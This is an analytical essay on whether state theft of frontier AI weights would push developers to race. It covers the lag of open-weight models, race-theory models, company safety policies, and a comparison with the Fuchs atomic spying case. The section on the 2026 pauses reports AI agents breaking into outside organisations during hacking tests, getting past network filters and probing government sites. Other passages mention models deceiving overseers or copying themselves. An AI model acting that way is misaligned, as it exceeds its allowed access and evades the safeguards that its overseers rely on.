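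Measurements differ on whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking, which was between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general lag of open-weight models had widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI's four-month estimate may be a little low. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average on its index of model ability. The best models have improved by about 14 points a year in Epoch AI's data, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

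A Chinese laboratory that stole the best American model on the day of its release would gain roughly four to eight months, less the time it took to get the copy running. After that, its own models would be about as good as the stolen one. A government without a strong laboratory would gain about four months, because it could otherwise have waited for an equally good open-weight model. The general public would gain the same if the thief published the weights. UK AISI regards this gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to repair their systems with the best closed models before attackers have anything comparable.

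The thief might get most of the benefit before the victim discovered the theft. Spies who copied a newly released model and went unnoticed for four months, as was typical in Mandiant's cases, would already have had half or more of its advantage.

An unreleased model is worth more to the thief. If its developer kept it for three months before release, the thief would gain those months too, for a total of seven to eleven months.

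Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, told Congress that insiders believe states regularly steal frontier weights, citing a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI (Mahmood 2026, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). If the insiders are right, the thefts have not brought China's public models level with American ones. The thieves may be keeping their copies for secret work, they may lack the chips to use them well, or the insiders may be wrong.

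### When the gain could last

Banerjee generally puts a low value on stolen weights, but he makes an exception for a model that speeds up AI research. He imagines OpenAI using an unreleased GPT-8 internally to make its AI research five times faster. A thief with a copy could speed up its own research too, and a country that was behind might overtake the leader. He thinks a model that doesn't speed up research may not be worth stealing.

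Suppose that a month of research without such a model counts as one unit of progress. In six months the developer makes 30 units and a rival without the model makes 6, so the rival falls 24 units further behind. A thief that got the full fivefold speed from its copy would make 30 units as well, and would fall no further behind. If it had too few chips and managed only double speed, it would make 12 units. It would still lose ground to the developer, but it would be 6 units better off than without the theft, and the benefit would grow by another unit each month. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

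If the thief only uses the stolen model for hacking or sells it, the thief's advantage shrinks each month as newer models appear. A stolen model used for research will also go out of date, but the thief keeps the discoveries and can build them into its next model. If that model is better at research than the stolen one, it can take over the work.

How much the thief would gain depends on whether research is limited by ideas or by chips. Researchers, human or artificial, have to test their ideas by training models, and Mahmood says that research and experiments use the vast majority of computing power at many frontier developers. A thief with a tenth of the chips could have tens of thousands of copies proposing experiments but be able to run only a few of those experiments. Its research would then speed up by a factor well below five. The speed-up would be larger if the copies were good at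 predicting which experiments were worth running, or at finding training methods that use fewer chips.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years of progress. That is longer than Chinese companies' measured lag, perhaps because they already make up some of the difference through distillation and methods adopted from abroad. If chips matter that much, a single theft would help a rival for a while, but the rival would then tend to fall as far behind as its chip supply would otherwise leave it.

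A thief's government could offset this by reassigning chips from other work. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the frontier laboratories, so there are many chips to reassign. The United States could do the same with its larger stock of chips.

CNAS argued in June 2026 that AI was getting close to speeding up AI research. It noted that MiniMax, one of the companies Anthropic accuses of distillation, claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

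### How carefully the thief would use it

The most likely state-backed recipients of a stolen American model are Chinese AI companies and China's armed forces and security services. CNAS reports that the security services have already adopted models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers for military modernisation and mass surveillance. An army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on a DeepSeek model.

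Most public evidence of how careful the companies are comes from tests of models they have released. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a published trick for getting round refusals. It never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task but complied when UK AISI asked again.

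These results concern what a member of the public can get from a finished product. A thief would probably keep a stolen research model to itself, so the model's refusals would matter less than how closely the thief's staff watched it and what they did if it deceived them or tried to copy itself elsewhere. The tests provide no evidence about either. Unless the thief had also stolen the developer's records, it would not know which faults the developer had already found. This alone would make the model riskier for the thief to use than it was for the developer, even if the thief were careful.

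People who write about the AI race often fill this gap with assumptions about what Chinese leaders believe. The Astral Codex Ten article argues that these leaders don't really expect AI to improve itself, because otherwise they would not be so relaxed about trailing by a year or two. In this view, they plan instead to put slightly weaker models into factories, robots and drones faster than America can. The account is based mostly on personal conversations and makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek. The article also mentions a debate within China about whether the country can put safety first without losing to America.

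If that is right, a Chinese government with a stolen model might use most of its copies in industry and the military, and the lasting gain from faster research would be small. That gain would be much larger if the weights went to DeepSeek and Liang could decide how to use them.

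## Would the company speed up to restore its lead?

A developer whose lead shrank from nine months to two would want to regain the lost time. It could put more people and chips to work on its next model, or spend less time testing it. Economists have studied such races since the 1980s, and most of their models predict that both companies work harder when the gap narrows, but these models leave out accidents. "Racing to the Precipice", a 2013 paper from Oxford, includes them, and in its model a shrinking lead makes the winner less careful.

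### Races for a prize

*Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), by the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers, models two firms racing to complete a series of research steps. The first to finish wins a prize, such as a patent. Each firm keeps deciding how much to spend, and the more it spends, the sooner it is likely to complete its next step. In the model, the leader spends more than the follower, and both spend more as the gap narrows. A firm far behind has little chance of winning, so it spends little and the leader can spend less too. When the firms are level, the next step may decide the race, so both spend more.

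Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro reached a similar result in the same year by studying a two-stage race, in which both firms increase their spending if the follower catches up. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Philippe Aghion and colleagues, 2001) studied industries in which the race never ends. Firms at the same technical level undercut each other's prices and earn little, so each has a strong reason to get ahead.

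A rival that steals a model's weights can go from far behind to close behind in the time it takes to copy the files. Under these race models, both sides would then try harder, the developer to regain its lead and the thief because it now has a real chance of winning.

It is less clear how much faster a frontier developer could go. It already spends billions on each model and has to order chips long in advance, so extra money would do little to speed it up for some months, unless a government crash programme supplied chips from elsewhere. The company could move chips from paying customers to research, but that would cost it revenue. Cutting safety testing would be quicker and cheaper, so that is the most likely way for a frontier developer to speed up. None of these economists was trying to model that response.

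### Races with accidents

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between speed and safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

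A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The three researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level equals the gap between it and the next team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap is 0.4 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.8. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.4, and a 40 per cent chance of success is worth 0.4 to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability 0.8, and the follower values that success at 0.5, which also comes to 0.4. The follower therefore gains nothing by cutting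 its safety to win. But if the leader raised its safety to 0.9, the follower could win at a safety level of 0.5, and would prefer that to the 0.45 it would get by losing. So 0.8 is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake it.

Suppose the follower steals the leader's model and the gap falls to 0.1. If everyone knows about the theft, the leader's safety falls to 0.2. If the leader doesn't know, its safety stays at 0.8, and the follower can overtake it with safety just under 0.7.

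| Situation | Real gap | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.4 | Leader | 0.8 | 20% |
| Theft that the leader doesn't discover | 0.1 | Thief | Just under 0.7 | 30% |
| Theft that everyone knows about | 0.1 | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |

The numbers are invented, and Armstrong and his colleagues did not discuss theft, but the pattern follows from their assumptions. The thief's gain adds 10 points to the risk, and the leader learning of that gain adds another 50. The leader would be better off not knowing, since it values a careful thief's probable success at 0.35 and its own reckless attempt at only 0.2.

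That comparison assumes the thief achieves the safety level it aims for. A thief who doesn't understand the stolen model's faults may aim for 0.7 and achieve much less. If the actual level were 0.2, the undiscovered theft would be as dangerous as the discovered one.

In the model, knowing more about the teams' capabilities raises the risk of disaster even without a theft. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if each knows both. Halving the enmity lowers the last figure to 23 per cent. Adding more teams usually raises the risk.

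A later paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, finds that learning about a rival's strength can make a race safer if the teams turn out to be far apart, or more dangerous if they turn out to be close. News of a theft almost always makes the race more dangerous, because the leader learns that its rival is closer than it thought.

The leader in the model also responds only to its nearest rival. For an American developer, that rival is usually another American company, and a theft by a Chinese laboratory would not change the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. If OpenAI were already 0.1 behind, a thief at the same distance might make no difference unless it were more hostile. Armstrong and his colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but their reasoning extends easily to teams with different enmities. An American follower at 0.1 with an enmity of 0.25 would keep the leader's safety at 0.4,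 and a thief at the same distance with an enmity of 0.5 would lower it to 0.2.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every firm equally. A company whose AI caused a limited disaster would in fact suffer more than its competitors, through lawsuits and lost customers, so it should be more careful than the model predicts. For the very largest disasters the assumption is reasonable, and it weakens a reason for restraint that many people count on, the fear of a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which companies race however big the danger, if coming second is very costly and the catastrophe would strike everyone whoever caused it. Under those conditions, a company that holds back gives up the prize and remains exposed to its rival's mistakes.

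A company might still be wrong to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the idea that each side does better by speeding up regardless of what the other does, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. A developer that responded to a theft by rushing out its next model would give the thief's side a reason to hurry. The thief could also hurry because it misjudged the developer's pace.

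### What the companies have promised

The developers have written some of this logic into their own safety policies, Anthropic most explicitly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, gives two of the reasons. Anthropic thought that less careful developers would take the lead if it slowed down alone. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because the admission could force it to stop.

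Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. In the first, Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The appendix containing this commitment gives no number of months. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match those competitors' precautions, and delay if it has to.

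If a state stole Anthropic's best model, the theft could release the company from both commitments. Anthropic could hardly claim a significant lead over a laboratory running a copy of its own model. A secretive thief also wouldn't supply evidence of its precautions, so Anthropic could not be confident that all its competitors were being careful.

The policy would not require Anthropic to speed up, and the company says it would strongly consider pausing in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. After a theft, though, any pause would be voluntary, and management would have to defend it to investors and perhaps to the US government.

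The commitment to delay probably does not bind Anthropic even now. The company defines "highly capable" largely by whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic said in a stock market filing on 10 November that it had met that threshold, judging by what it expected from future models (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had said that its newest released model probably did not meet it. The other half of the test, clear evidence that nobody else is close, is harder to satisfy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the end of the month that leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If so, the theft would change Anthropic's obligations very little. It would matter more if Anthropic had first pulled well ahead.

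The same policy recommends that, once AI can greatly speed up research, all developers be able to argue strongly that even a state-backed team couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing their weights. Anthropic expects this to need roughly SL4 security. A theft would refute that argument. But this is a recommendation, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own, so a developer that could no longer make the argument would have no duty to stop.

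*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the policy's rewrite from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise it. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this view, the new text openly describes what the company would have done anyway.

OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and check that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes these conditions in full. OpenAI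 (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

Whether the clause applies depends largely on the word "releases". A thief that published the weights, or sold access to a copy with its refusals removed, would presumably have released a high-risk system without safeguards. A thief that used the copy only inside its own laboratory would not have released anything, so the clause would not apply. If OpenAI knew of the theft only from a classified source, it also couldn't explain an adjustment to the public. The promise to remain more protective would barely constrain OpenAI if the copy had no safeguards at all, so the check on overall risk would be the main limit. A company eager to release its model could argue that the stolen copy had already made the harm possible and that its own release added little.

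Google DeepMind took a broader position in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which presented its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and said that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations did something similar. If a rival ran a stolen model without any precautions, Google DeepMind would have a strong reason not to adopt its own.

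### Reasons to slow down

A company that expects another theft has less to gain from hurrying. Suppose it responds to a theft by skipping its three months of safety work, which extends its lead from two months to five. If the thief still has access to the network and copies the new model too, the company loses that lead and has still released a poorly tested model, which the thief now has as well.

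Aghion and his colleagues found something similar for whole industries. A little imitation speeds up innovation because it puts more firms level with each other, but a lot of imitation slows it down because innovators expect to keep too little of the reward. A single theft looks like a little imitation, and a permanent leak looks like a lot. A leak would probably discourage an AI developer less than it would the maker of an ordinary product, because a state that uses a stolen model for spying or research takes none of the developer's customers. The developer still earns most of the money it expected but loses its lead, and how far that discourages it depends on how much it cares about being ahead.

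Anthropic cares a great deal about its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei described the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which it pulls others towards safer practices by example. He thinks this still works from behind, but less powerfully, and he admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists charges against the company from one of its critics, Nathan Calvin. Calvin points to a blunter comment Anthropic made this autumn, "you can't do safety from second place", and to its deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy internal spending on computing to accelerate AI research. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made in the other direction, including delaying its Mythos model. A company with these beliefs could see losing its lead as a safety problem in itself and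 feel justified in speeding up.

Repairing security also takes staff and time away from the next model. Anthropic's recent work gives an idea of how much. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run the models, had already moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, were following. Anthropic had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make its weights harder to steal. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was replacing outside software with its own.

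A company whose weights had just been stolen would need to do much of this work, and probably faster. The people who can secure a training cluster are often the people who run it, so serious repairs would delay the next model for at least some weeks, even if management didn't want a pause. Once the work was done, the company might race harder, trusting that its next lead would be safe.

American rivals that had not lost anything would keep working while the victim made repairs. If OpenAI were three months behind Anthropic, a six-week pause for repairs would erase nearly half of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, on top of what it had lost to the thief. The victim would therefore have a reason to repair as little as possible, unless its competitors found the same intruder in their own networks and had to stop as well.

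### The pauses of 2026

No developer has had to decide in public whether to speed up after a theft, but in 2026 several had to respond to a different loss of control. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic then searched 141,000 of its own test runs and disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar admissions by Meta in August and Google in September.

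OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India and the Associated Press reported OpenAI's wider pause in September.

| When | What the company stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in |
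| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and the riskier training environments | Several weeks | Its models' break-ins during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it trusted its new safeguards | An agent in training got past network filters; others had probed US government sites |
| OpenAI, late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour |
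| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

The pauses show that leading developers can stop valuable work at short notice while competitors are close behind. Investors did not obviously punish them for it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose after its November announcement and were up about 8 per cent early that day. However, one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays" to Anthropic's launches.

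They were also small compared with how fast the companies were moving. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company that lost six full weeks in a year would still make as much progress as in 92 weeks at the old rate. Anthropic lost less than that because its other research continued during the delay.

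Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, well short of the 60 to 90 days he recommended for the industry, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Because the wait is self-imposed, Anthropic could easily drop it, and doing so would be an obvious step if the company needed to recover time quickly.

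A break-in by a company's own agents resembles a theft in some ways. In both cases the company learns that it doesn't control what passes in and out of its network. It has to find out how this happened, and many of the same people have to make the repairs. But while a pause deals with the danger from misbehaving agents, because the company can switch them off, it does nothing about a copy of the model on someone else's computers. The incidents of 2026 also gave no rival a better model, and they embarrassed four leading American developers within about ten weeks, so each had some reason to slow down at the same time. A theft could hit one company and leave its competitors free to carry on.

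The November delay is a closer comparison, because Anthropic accepted it partly to protect its weights. Amodei puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, so a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of it. If a theft had already cut the gap to two months, the same delay would use up more than two-thirds. Amodei's main objection to stopping AI development altogether is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and a theft by one of them would make that fear much more immediate. A company in this position would probably still stop for long enough to shut the thief out, but it would be much less likely to take the further weeks it had planned for testing its next model.

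## Did the discovery of atomic spying speed up the American bomb programme?

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, from 1944 to 1946 and gave the Soviet Union detailed information on how to build an atomic bomb. He signed a confession in January 1950. Four days later President Harry Truman ordered work to continue on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that nobody yet knew how to make, and in March he raised its priority, a decision the confession did affect. Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed* says the confession is commonly thought to have prompted the programme itself, but the dates don't support this for the January decision.

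| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 23 September 1949 | Truman announces the test |
| 30 October 1949 | The government's scientific advisers on atomic energy oppose an all-out hydrogen bomb programme |
| 27 January 1950 | Fuchs signs a confession in London |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb to continue |
| 2 February 1950 | British police arrest Fuchs, and the American atomic energy commissioners learn of his confession |
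| 24 February 1950 | The defence secretary proposes an "all-out" programme |
| 10 March 1950 | Truman orders preparations to produce hydrogen bomb materials in quantity |

### The response to the Soviet test

In early September 1949 American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the Pacific, and scientists traced it to a Soviet atomic bomb. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972) is the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that owned the country's nuclear plants and its weapons laboratory. It describes from inside the Commission what followed the detection. Hewlett and Duncan saw all of the Commission's files but had to leave out classified details of weapon design.

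Most newspapers agreed that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb about two years sooner than American intelligence had predicted. The Commission had already helped draft a plan to produce more nuclear material for atomic bombs. The test strengthened the case for the plan, and Truman signed an order in October.

The hydrogen bomb had attracted much less interest. Los Alamos had studied it since the war, but Truman seems not to have heard of it. On 30 September Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, drafted a memorandum arguing that the United States had lost its absolute advantage and could regain it only through a "quantum jump" such as the hydrogen bomb. His reasoning was much like that of the leader in Harris and Vickers' model of a race, who works harder as the follower closes in. A White House official whom Strauss knew from the navy told Truman about the weapon, and Truman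 wanted the question brought to him quickly.

Scientists also pressed for faster work. The physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez flew from California to Washington in October to argue for the bomb. Los Alamos responded to the test by proposing a six-day week and more staff, according to Herbert York's article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*.

The strongest opposition came from the Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer. The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October, consulted military and intelligence officials, and advised against an all-out effort. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote, in an addendum quoted by the Nuclear Museum, that the weapon's practical effect was "almost one of genocide". Others doubted its military value or objected to the cost. Making its materials would use reactors that could otherwise produce material for atomic bombs.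 In November, three of the five commissioners also opposed all-out development.

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb had more political backing than its opponents. Strauss's *Letter to President Harry S Truman* asked for development "at highest priority". The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote on 23 November that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one "would be intolerable". In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners warned Truman that the congressional committee on atomic energy was preparing to act and some of its members had come back from the laboratories enthusiastic. A senator had also mentioned the secret weapon on television.

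On 20 January 1950 the congressional committee was close to agreeing that the country should start building plants for the new bomb before anyone knew whether it would work. Six days later Secretary of State Dean Acheson told David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, that the pressure for a decision was too great for any delay. The commissioners did not learn of Fuchs's confession until a week after that.

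Truman settled the question on 31 January in a meeting of about ten minutes. Lilienthal objected that the government had never examined its reliance on weapons of mass destruction. Truman replied that a quiet examination would have been possible if the senator had not spoken out, but that he now had no choice. In a fairly cautious order, Truman (1950) asked the Commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible and to set the scale and pace of the work jointly with the Department of Defense.

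### Who knew about Fuchs

American codebreakers had been reading parts of wartime Soviet intelligence cables, in a project now called Venona. The cables led investigators to Fuchs in 1949. Using them in court would have exposed the project, so the British needed a confession. The United States kept the project secret until 1995.

Even senior politicians got an incomplete account. In a February 1950 newspaper report, *British Atomic Scientist Is Said To Have Given Russia Highly Secret Information*, Senator Brien McMahon, the chairman of the congressional committee, said that Fuchs came under suspicion after the American government sent the British some "information" in late December. But the inquiry had begun earlier. Hewlett and Duncan found that the minutes of the Commission's 2 November meeting, which three commissioners attended, mention an FBI letter about a British case of atomic espionage.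 They don't say whether the letter named Fuchs, and nobody at the Commission seems to have connected the case with the hydrogen bomb.

Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* claims that Truman's advisers tensely discussed Fuchs on 31 January, before recommending the bomb. This is very unlikely, because Lilienthal and another commissioner, Henry Smyth, attended that meeting. Both were present two days later, when Strauss told the commissioners about Fuchs's confession as fresh news from the FBI.

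Truman, Acheson or the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, could have known about Fuchs and said nothing. Hewlett and Duncan wrote while Venona was still secret, so they may have missed something. But Truman had little need of Fuchs as a reason for his decision, because officials already assumed that the Soviet Union might build a hydrogen bomb. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes another of Truman's directives from the same day, which ordered a review of national strategy in light of the Soviet Union's "possible thermonuclear bomb capability".

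### What the exposure changed

The news became public on 3 February. "Apparently we are in a hell of a mess," McMahon told the congressional committee that morning.

Robert LeBaron, who chaired the military's liaison committee with the Commission, asked two generals to assess the damage. They concluded that Fuchs's information could significantly increase Soviet capabilities. LeBaron warned Johnson that the Soviet Union might be much closer to a hydrogen bomb than anyone had believed. On 24 February, with the support of the Joint Chiefs, Johnson proposed an "all-out program" to Truman and said that anything less would put the nation's security at risk.

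The Joint Chiefs' change of position is the best evidence that Fuchs's exposure mattered. On 13 January they saw no need for a "crash" programme, but six weeks later they supported an all-out one. The main thing they had learned in between was that Fuchs was a spy.

The generals had inferred from what Fuchs knew what the Soviet Union might have, and had no new evidence about Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb. On 1 March Smyth pointed out that no recent intelligence justified reconsidering the scale of the effort, and that nobody on either side had suggested a way to go faster.

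Truman nevertheless approved a stronger order on 10 March. He made the work more urgent, told the Commission to prepare for quantity production, and approved a test of the basic principles. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, think the Fuchs case "definitely influenced" this order. They are probably right, but much of what it authorised was already under way or had already been requested. LeBaron had asked for production beyond the needs of a test at a meeting on 2 February. According to Hewlett and Duncan, nobody at that meeting used the Fuchs case as an argument. On 10 February, the Commission told Congress that it was planning such production.

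Truman's advisers also told him he could not bring the essential tests forward. Los Alamos put most of its staff on a six-day week in March, but it had proposed this change in response to the Soviet test. The exposure of the spying therefore seems to have helped officials win approval for a larger programme, but not to have brought its next test forward.

Fear of a Soviet lead persisted long after the news about Fuchs. Galison and Bernstein's *In any light* describes how the physicist Edward Teller, the bomb's main advocate, recruited scientists by warning that the Soviet Union might be ahead. In 1952 Foster, then acting secretary of defence, still wanted the government to assume that the Russians "may be as far along as we are" (*Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*). None of this persuaded Truman to reopen talks with Moscow. A newsletter from the Federation of American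 Scientists (FAS) reports that he said on 9 February that the bombs called for no new approach to the Soviet Union.

### What the secrets were worth

According to Hirsch and Mathews, historians think Fuchs's information saved the Soviet Union one or perhaps two years on the atomic bomb. Without it, the Soviet test might have come between August 1950 and August 1951. The American drive for a hydrogen bomb began with that test, so the theft may have brought the American programme forward by a year or more, mostly through the thief's use of what it took. Truman would have faced much the same pressure in January 1950 if nobody had ever caught Fuchs. (The estimate of a year or more is a rough one. The Korean War began in June 1950 and might have started an American programme anyway.)

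Fuchs's information about the hydrogen bomb was much less useful. He had attended a secret conference on it at Los Alamos in April 1946. The design then was a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. An atomic bomb would heat part of the deuterium until its nuclei began to fuse, and the heat from fusion would spread the reaction through the rest.

Neither step worked. The atomic bomb could not make pure deuterium hot enough to fuse, so the designers planned to add tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen that fuses at a lower temperature. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett calculated that the bomb would need far more tritium than Teller's group had assumed. A reactor that makes one kilogram of tritium could make about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Ulam and Fermi then found that even if the fuel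 ignited, it would probably lose heat faster than the reaction could replace it.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, set this out in a secret memorandum in May 1952. He wrote it partly to correct a widespread belief that Fuchs had helped the Soviet Union towards a hydrogen bomb. If Soviet scientists had followed Fuchs's information, Bethe argued, they would have failed, as the Americans had. The generals' alarm in February 1950 was therefore based on a design that American scientists showed within the year to be unworkable.

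Bethe was in a bitter dispute with Teller at the time, so he had a reason to play down the danger. Hirsch and Mathews also relied on American evidence and could not check what Soviet scientists had done with the information. Even a bad design might have shown them that the Americans were taking the idea seriously. An article in the New York Review of Books lists Fuchs, Soviet research and American public statements as sources from which Soviet scientists knew that such weapons were possible. It finds no sign that Stalin hesitated to build one, so an American decision to hold back might not have stopped him.

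American progress depended on solving physics problems that a presidential order could not solve. In August 1950, five months after Truman raised the programme's priority, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* called it "still impossible to say" whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller thought of using the energy of an atomic bomb to compress the fuel before it burned. The United States tested a bomb of this kind, code-named Mike, on 1 November 1952. The extra money and staff may have helped, but Bethe attributed the breakthrough to a series of accidents.

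Hirsch and Mathews suggest that the Mike test gave the Soviet Union more help than Fuchs had. The explosion scattered debris around the world, and the unusual mixture of heavy elements in it showed that the fuel had been compressed. Vannevar Bush, who had chaired the panel that examined debris from the 1949 Soviet test, wanted to delay Mike partly for this reason. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb of this type three years after Mike, in 1955, and Bethe thought it would have needed about that long to use the clue. He admitted that he couldn't prove that the Soviet Union had used it, and Soviet weapons scientists have since denied learning anything useful from the debris. The British did learn from samples of Soviet debris that the Americans had given them.

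### The damage to British-American cooperation

The Soviet test and the exposure of Fuchs had opposite effects on American relations with Britain. The test made secrecy look pointless, and Truman and the congressional committee became more willing to work with the British. In December 1949 the Americans offered to let British scientists into every part of their programme. Under the offer, Britain would limit its own plants and exchange its plutonium for American weapons. Britain accepted complete collaboration in principle. By 18 January 1950 two State Department officials saw only two major problems left, Britain's wish to build more plants and the sharing of civilian technology. The Commission was less keen on the deal.

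Hewlett and Duncan write that hopes for a closely integrated programme with Britain ended when the commissioners heard about Fuchs. They add that the plan might have failed anyway, since Congress was suspicious and Britain wanted its own bombs eventually. The news also started a quarrel at the Commission over who had let British officials hold passes to the building.

Johnson was using the exposure of Fuchs to speed up the American programme, but the exposure may also have slowed it through the breakdown. Teller told the congressional committee on 3 March that, despite Fuchs, he would welcome several British scientists to work on the hydrogen bomb.

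A similar quarrel could follow if a model were stolen through an ally. The British AI Security Institute, which tested Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, also tests leading American models before their release. If a British tester leaked the weights of one, American companies would probably stop giving the institute early access, at least for a while, and so lose an outside check on their models.

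### How a stolen model would differ

Fuchs's secrets were closer to algorithmic secrets than to a model's weights. A bomb design was useless without uranium, reactors and factories, and the Americans expected to spend as much as $350 million on a single addition to their uranium plant. The Soviet test came more than three years after Fuchs left Los Alamos, but a thief with enough chips could run a stolen model within days. The victim would also have less reason to doubt that the stolen model worked, because it would be running the same model itself.

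The Americans also learned of the Soviet bomb before they learned that Fuchs had helped the Soviets build it. By then they had spent four months responding to the bomb, so his exposure could change little. A company whose model had been stolen might learn of the theft first, from a log or an intelligence agency, while the thief was using the copy in secret. The news of the theft would then have to prompt the response, as the Soviet test did in 1949, and could have a much larger effect than the exposure of Fuchs.

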